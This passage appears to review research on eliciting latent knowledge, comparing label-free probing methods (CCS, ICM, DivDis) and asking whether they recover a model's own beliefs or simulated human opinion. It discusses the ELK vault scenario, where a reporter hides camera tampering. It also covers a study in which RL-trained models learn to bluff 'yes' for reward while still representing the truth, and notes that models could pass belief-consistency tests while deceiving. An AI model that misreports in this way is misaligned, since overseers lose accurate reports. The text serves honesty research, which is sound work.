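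The same paper describes another 2023 benchmark, by Roger and other researchers, that tests for this difficulty directly. The models learn several proxies for an outcome, and each method trains only on examples where the proxies match the outcome. The benchmark then tests whether the method can predict the outcome reliably.

### Could the last bits come without labels?

Burns hoped to identify the model's own estimate without labels. One of his tests uses questions too hard for any person. The predicted human answer should be "I don't know", an output near 0.5, while the model's own estimate should be close to 0 or 1 if the model can answer the question. The candidate that stays far from 0.5 would then be the model's own estimate.

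This test works only if people are aware of what they don't know. Most people are quite sure that red angers bulls, so the human-belief candidate would be confident about it too. A simulated crank would be confident about nearly everything. CCS probes would also be a poor choice for this test because their outputs don't reliably show how confident a model is.

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. The misaligned system's answer would differ from the model's own estimate exactly when the system lies. To lie deliberately, the simulated system has to keep track of its lies, so the activations behind its answer should predict these disagreements better than the activations behind the honest answer. Burns offered this only as a rough sketch. The approach wouldn't identify human belief, because a person who is wrong about bulls isn't lying.

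Researchers can identify without labels which of a probe's two groups is "true". Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, use the logic of "and" to do this, which makes CCS fully unsupervised. But knowing which group is "true" doesn't separate truth from human belief.

### Labels that don't depend on current opinion

Researchers could ask a model about a drug trial that was still running when its training ended, and use the published result as the label. The outcome wasn't in the training text, and the people who wrote that text didn't know it. But the model's own forecast will often be wrong too. If it beat the human forecast on only 60% of the questions where the two disagreed, researchers would need about 130 such questions to identify the model's own forecast with 99% probability.

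Slow, laborious checks can settle other questions now. Engineers can test a program thoroughly, scientists can run a long experiment, and a computer can check a formal proof. If each check takes a month, collecting 30 random labels is impractical, but collecting three to seven well-chosen ones may be feasible, so it helps to have a list of candidates before running any checks. The labels would still cover only what people can check with enough effort, so a simulated expert who is right about programs and wrong about everything harder to test would pass.

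Past mistakes are an easier source of trusted labels. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but a bacterium turned out to cause many of them. However, today's training text includes the correction, so questions about ulcers can distinguish the truth from what people believed in 1970 or what badly informed people believe now, but not from what a present-day doctor believes. A model trained only on old text would avoid this problem, though the ones built so far are weak. Corrected mistakes may also be unrepresentative of mistakes in general, because people eventually found convincing evidence against them.

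### Training candidates to disagree

Rerunning CCS from a new starting point is a poor way to produce a list of candidates. Roger found that repeated runs gave roughly the same direction where CCS was accurate. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method, DivDis, that forces the candidates to differ. Its running example is a set of labeled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn the animal or the background, and these labels can't show which it has learned, but one labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would.

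DivDis trains one network with several output units, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier $f_i$. It uses the labeled photographs and a second, unlabeled set in which animals and backgrounds appear in other combinations. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

The first term makes every head fit the labeled data. The term $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, so minimizing it pushes the predictions towards independence. Rewarding plain disagreement would not work, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on everything while using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabeled item the same label, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the terms' weights.

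To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabeled items by how much the heads disagree, gets labels for the top few and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the labeled set, every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 chosen labels, while an ordinary pair of classifiers with the same selection step scored 36.0%. With four labels, DivDis still beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On another image task, a single label was enough to pick the better head.

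These results depend on the right feature being among the candidates. In a harder test, each item combined four pictures from different datasets, and each picture predicted the label in the training data. The table shows the best accuracy any head achieved on each picture.

| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
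| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Even with four heads for four features, DivDis barely found the feature that was hardest to learn. If truth were as hard to find in a model's activations as the photographs were here, no number of labels could select it, because it would not be among the candidates.

DivDis could in principle separate truth from human belief. Researchers would use questions people can answer as the labeled data and harder questions as the unlabeled data, then choose between the heads using a few expensive checks. But people are often right about hard questions too, so truth and human belief are not independent. If they agree on 80% of a balanced set, their mutual information is 0.28 bits. The loss would then penalise the pair of heads that researchers want, and could be lower for a pair in which one head tracks truth or human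 belief and the other tracks an unrelated feature. To avoid this, the unlabeled set would need questions on which human belief is wrong about half the time, and researchers would need some idea of the answers to choose them.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies on pretrained Llama models, using their datasets with strong competing features. The first combines many probes into an ensemble, in the hope that at least one of them has found the truth. They took either random directions or the leading PCA directions, 128 or 256 at a time, and added up the probes' scores in one of two ways:

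- **Consensus weighting** adds probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training items, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out.
- **Easy-task weighting** measures each probe's AUROC on a labeled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. The weight is proportional to $e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$.

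Consensus weighting does not favour truth over other widely shared features. Easy-task weighting does favour truth, but it averages over the candidates instead of choosing one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance, but alongside 255 probes at chance it gets only 18% of the total weight.

The second remedy trains a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the unlabeled hard items and an ordinary supervised loss on the labeled number comparisons. The unlabeled items should lead the probe to features that matter for the hard task, and the labels on the easy number comparisons should rule out features unrelated to correctness.

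Both remedies helped only in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes did not track political stance over factual correctness, as the other methods did. But when the prompt asked for comments to be sorted by sexual explicitness, the ensembles and the mixed probe still tracked toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally to an ensemble made the results worse when a professor's opinion competed with the truth.

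The easy labels worked better alone for spotting malicious computer commands. When nearly all the training examples were safe, the probe trained only on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This was well above both remedies, probably because the probe never used the unbalanced examples, while the CCS loss and the PCA directions depend on them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the number-comparison probe reached only 0.67.

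Neither remedy made the scores for unanswerable political opinions much less confident than those for maths. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of item in the same way, and close to 100% if the method gave all the opinions the same middling score. It was below 60% for every label-free, easy-to-hard and combined method.

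The easy labels also limit what these remedies could achieve at best. People know which of two numbers is larger, so labels for such comparisons can't help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for human belief. They can still provide evidence against a probe for political stance, because stance doesn't predict which number is larger.

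## Does a model that knows more than humans change the answer?

Most experiments on label-free methods use questions that well-informed people can answer, so the truth and informed opinion give the same labels. If a model knew things that nobody knows, its estimates would differ from anything a person would say. A label-free method could then return either that knowledge or a prediction of human opinion.

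### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Some actions produce good footage even though the diamond disappears, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to predict the tampering, but it outputs only the footage, so people viewing it don't learn about the tampering.

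Developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- A **direct translator** finds where the predictor keeps track of the diamond and puts that information into human terms.
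- A **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes.

Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels each case according to what really happened. These labels would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very careful observer who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. That reporter would give wrong answers only when the tampering relied on something no human understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors.

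Training on human labels gives a direct advantage to a model that simulates a human, because the simulation reproduces the labelers' mistakes. A label-free method removes that advantage, but it can still find the simulated human's answers instead of the model's own beliefs, since both can be coherent. Christiano and colleagues warned that, as language models improve, it may become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

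### Which reporter is simpler to learn?

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training might favour the translator if it penalised something that only the simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues looked for a plausible case in which each of several such penalties would fail. The table lists four of these penalties.

| Penalty | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
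|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only the meaning of some internal variables. | As the predictor grows, the translation can become longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. |
| Computation time | The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look it up. | Working out what a person would conclude may be cheap. |
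| Use of late results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage. | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. |
| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator may report obvious tampering but miss hidden tampering in a nearly identical case. | A reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. |

The failure in the third row is easiest to see with a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After tampering, he may or may not take the diamond, but people will certainly believe it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe would say "safe" before it can determine whether he will take the diamond.

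The complexity argument suggests that greater ability could make truth harder to find. If a model's concepts become less like ours, translating them takes more work, while simulating a person takes no more than before. The problem may be worse in a language model, because it already has a model of human reasoning from learning to predict human writing, whereas the vault's reporter has to build its own. A probe might find predicted human opinion as easily as truth.

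Christiano and colleagues suspect that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest reporter could pass them all, because checks that no dishonest reporter could pass would determine the truth on their own. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think a check might exist that makes honesty much easier than cheating. Their counterexamples show that a penalty could fail but don't establish that it would in practice.

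Detecting a simulator directly is also hard. One idea is to test whether the reporter makes it easier to predict people's answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, point out that training could produce a scrambled simulator that gives no such help. Unscrambling it could be harder than building a predictor of people from scratch.

### Why a superhuman predictor might represent the truth

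Burns was more optimistic in 2022. He imagined a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates and becomes good at predicting articles from the future. Such a model would need to predict events, many of which nobody yet has an opinion about. He argued in two steps that it would also represent whether statements about them are true:

1. Suppose a prompt contains many questions that the model can answer but no person can, each followed by the correct answer. The model should continue with correct answers to new questions of the same kind.
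2. To do this, the model has to represent whether an answer is true. The truth of the earlier answers tells it what sort of speaker it is imitating, and therefore what comes next.

The first step is plausible but not obvious, because ordinary text contains few lists of correct answers to questions nobody can answer. The model would have to infer whether the writer has superhuman knowledge or is guessing. Suppose a knowledgeable writer answers correctly with probability 0.9 and a guesser with probability 0.6, and the model starts with odds of a million to one against the writer being knowledgeable. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the writer is knowledgeable by 1.5, so after 35 correct answers the writer is more likely to be knowledgeable than guessing.

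Researchers don't have 35 such answers to put in the prompt. A label-free method would have to supply them itself. If its first labels followed human opinion, the prompt would suggest an ordinary human writer instead.

Burns estimated a chance of about 75% to 80% that a superhuman model would represent truth in this way, including cases where it would do so only after an easy change to its prompt or training. Christiano replied that he thought the chance was better than even for at least some time after models pass human level. For him, the main question was whether reporting the truth is simpler than giving whatever answer minimises the training loss, and he didn't think Burns had shown that it is.

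Burns had two serious worries. One was that a model's knowledge might not be connected to language. MuZero, a system that learned board games without text, plays extremely well, but nothing links its understanding of a game to sentences about it. A language model might similarly predict the result of an experiment without ever computing whether a sentence about that result is true. This problem concerned Christiano most, especially for models whose later training no longer ties them to human text.

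The other worry was that a model trained on human text would still represent what a human would say is true, and that CCS might find this instead of the truth. This is why he wanted to list the truth-like features and eliminate the wrong ones. He also guessed that the models of 2022 had no feature for the truth separate from what a human would say is true. If he was right, experiments on those models could not show which one a label-free method finds when a model represents both.

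### Why human opinion might remain easier to find

A model of any size predicts text better if it knows what people believe. When someone who believes that red angers bulls writes about a bullfight, the next word depends on that belief and not on how bulls see colour. Knowing the facts helps with other text, such as laboratory results, corrections and the output of computer programs. A larger model should therefore become better at estimating both the truth and what people think.

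There is little evidence about which of these gains matters more to a label-free method. Wen and colleagues found that, on TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on the answer key with an 8-billion-parameter model but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Truth may have become more salient in the larger model, or the larger model may just have been better at predicting informed opinion, since well-informed people know these answers. Alice's implied opinion misled many CCS probes on Chinchilla but not on the smaller models in the replication, which is one reason for caution.

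### Settled questions and open questions

Whether superhuman knowledge helps may depend on how firmly people hold a view. We can see this in the simple model from earlier, which builds on an example from *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* and assumes that one hidden source produces all the labels. In that model, the labeling from the more predictable source has the higher mutual predictability.

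Suppose the model gives each label from its own estimate a probability of 0.9. On settled questions that most people get wrong, it might give the popular answer a probability of 0.95. The popular labels then score higher by $\log_2(0.95/0.9)=0.078$ bits per item, or about 8 bits over 100 items. On open questions, people have no view and would mostly guess, so the model might give their answers a probability of only 0.6. The labels from its own estimate then score higher by $\log_2(0.9/0.6)=0.585$ bits per item, or about 58 bits over 100 items.

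A real dataset could contain both kinds of question. The table gives the mutual predictability of three labelings, in bits, for 50 settled questions and 50 open ones.

| Labeling | Settled questions | Open questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | −7.6 | −7.6 | −15.2 |
| Predicted human answer | −3.7 | −36.8 | −40.5 |
| Human answer if settled, own estimate if open | −3.7 | −7.6 | −11.3 |

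The mixed labeling scores higher than either of the first two. Without it, the open questions would help the method get the settled ones right, because the model's own estimate has a much higher total than the other labeling. The mixed labeling corresponds to a persona with superhuman knowledge of unexplored subjects and conventional opinions about everything else. The calculation assumes that the model can predict this persona as confidently as the other sources, which may not be true. If it can, a method could give correct answers that no person knows while repeating common misconceptions.

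These figures are invented, and the result is only a prediction. Researchers could test it on questions that most people get wrong but the model can answer correctly. If the prediction is right, ICM's accuracy on these questions should fall as more people agree on the wrong answer. If it doesn't, something other than the predictability of popular belief is determining the labels. The prediction applies only to ICM and similar methods, because CCS depends on variance in the activations.

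### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues' author-gender task comes closest to testing a label-free method on something a model does better than people. Each item pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the model has to pick the man's post. ICM was about 80% accurate, while five annotators were 60% accurate on 100 of the test pairs.

If ICM's accuracy on those 100 pairs was also about 80%, its labels must have differed from the annotators' on at least 20 of them, and ICM must have been right on at least two thirds of the pairs where they differed.

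However, this doesn't show that ICM recovered knowledge against a strong human belief. A score of 60% on 100 pairs could be luck, and on another 48 pairs the annotators were only 53.8% accurate (129 of 240 answers, if each of the five people judged every pair). They may have been guessing, in which case their answers would have been hard to predict and the task would resemble the open questions in the calculation.

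The annotators could also have shared a misleading stereotype, such as the idea that posts about sport come from men. In that case, their answers would have been easy to predict and ICM's success would be stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the five annotators agreed, which would help to decide between these explanations. They also don't give ICM's accuracy on pairs where most annotators chose the same wrong post.

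The existing pairs might be too few for this analysis anyway. If five people each had a 60% chance of being right and answered independently, at least four of them would be wrong on about nine pairs in 100. A better experiment would use a few hundred pairs on which most people make the same mistake.

The training text is also more likely to teach a model the truth in this task than on a question where a misconception is popular. Bloggers often reveal their gender, for example by mentioning a husband or wife, so a model can learn directly how men and women tend to write. People rarely publish guesses about the gender of anonymous bloggers, so the model has little human opinion to learn instead. The blog collection itself has been public since 2006, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama was trained on it.

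The experiment shows that a label-free method can bring out an ability greater than that of ordinary people, but it leaves open what happens when people are confident and wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the model's own estimate?

Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. This gives a model feedback that doesn't come from human opinion, since a popular wrong answer gets no reward. This training could therefore make the model's own estimate more accurate and easier to find. No published experiment appears to have measured whether it makes truth easier for a label-free method to find.

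The closest evidence comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), in which small models were trained on logic puzzles to say whether a claim followed from a set of facts and rules. If the model said "no", it earned a reward $r$ only if it also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. If it said "yes", it earned a reward $b$ even without a valid proof. This imitates judgments such as "this program contains no bugs", which ordinary tests can refute but never confirm.

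When a claim doesn't follow, answering "yes" is a bluff that always pays $b$. An honest "no" pays $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the model's list passes the check. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honesty would survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

For their main model, which had 3 billion parameters, $p$ started at 0.77. Every run at a ratio of 0.80 ended in bluffing, and no run at a ratio above 1 did. Four runs at 0.95 became less honest at first, then recovered because training had raised $p$ to about 0.87. In control runs, the program rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as at the start, and every control run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

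Bottman and Oblomkov then checked whether the bluffing models still represented the right answers, using a linear probe they had fitted before reinforcement learning. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so their activations still separated claims that follow from claims that don't. But with its original cutoff, the probe marked 55% to 98% of the claims that don't follow as following, because training had moved the activations for those claims in that direction.

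This shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's answers without erasing what it represents, but not that the right answer became easier to find without labels. CCS removes average shifts before it trains, which might correct the problem with the cutoff. But if the two kinds of claim moved closer together, truth would account for less of the variance, and CCS might be more likely to miss it. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't measure this, and their puzzles involve no human opinion that CCS could find instead of the truth.

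Other kinds of training after pretraining also affect how models use what they represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with versions that had been trained further. In every model, linear probes told true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including statements with "not". Several of the pretrained models still gave poor answers about these statements, and the later training corrected those answers.

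In a second task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Later training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average. In the two models with saved intermediate versions, this change appeared when developers trained them on example dialogues, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

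Laubrock's results matter for ICM because ICM relies on a pretrained model's predictions rather than its activations. If the model represents the truth but doesn't use it in its predictions, ICM may be unable to find it. A probe could find the truth in the activations, but without labels it might find another feature instead.

### How can anyone tell what a model believes?

Researchers need other evidence of a model's own estimate to decide whether a label-free method has returned it. A probe trained on correct labels can show that the activations contain information about the correct answers, but not that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues caution that the general truth directions they found may play no part in making a model's outputs truthful.

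Christiano and colleagues look for knowledge in a model's predictions of consequences. If the vault's predictor correctly predicts the effects of tampering but its reporter answers that there was none, the system has information that is missing from its answer. Researchers could test a language model the same way by asking whether red angers bulls and, separately, how a bull would respond to a still red cape and a moving blue one. A popular but wrong answer to the first question and a correct answer to the second would suggest that the model has the right information. But if the second prompt read like a story, the model might predict what a novelist would write about the bull instead of what the bull would do.

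Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model's stated beliefs explain its choices. They describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to diagnose the patient or decline to do so. If the stated probability $p$ contains everything the model uses to judge whether the patient is ill, its choice $a$ should provide no further information about the patient's true condition $\theta$:

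$$a\perp\theta\mid p$$

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of disease but diagnoses only 40 of them as ill. If 45% of those 40 have the disease, compared with 20% of the other 60, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four models or settings across four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations failed. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the choice as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. A second test checked whether the choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and only one of the 16 combinations clearly failed it.

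They also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent. A patient's overall probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities of disease given each possible value of another detail, such as a later symptom, weighted by how likely each value is. The models often broke this rule. Those that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well on the coherence test, so coherence is an unreliable guide to whether a model acts on what it reports.

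Researchers could adapt the first test to compare two candidate labelings. They would give a model decisions that depend on whether a popular belief is true, and see which labeling better explains its choices. But a model that simulates a person throughout will report that person's beliefs and make that person's choices, so its choices will match its reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports, and that a sophisticated model could pass while deceiving people.

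A pretrained model's choices are particularly hard to interpret, because it is trained to predict what a person would choose, even if that choice is a mistake. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes makes choices more informative, since a model that acts on a popular misconception gets less reward. Researchers could train a model this way on some decisions, then test it on new ones where the popular belief leads to a worse result. Its choices would be better evidence of its own estimate, although the training might have changed that estimate.
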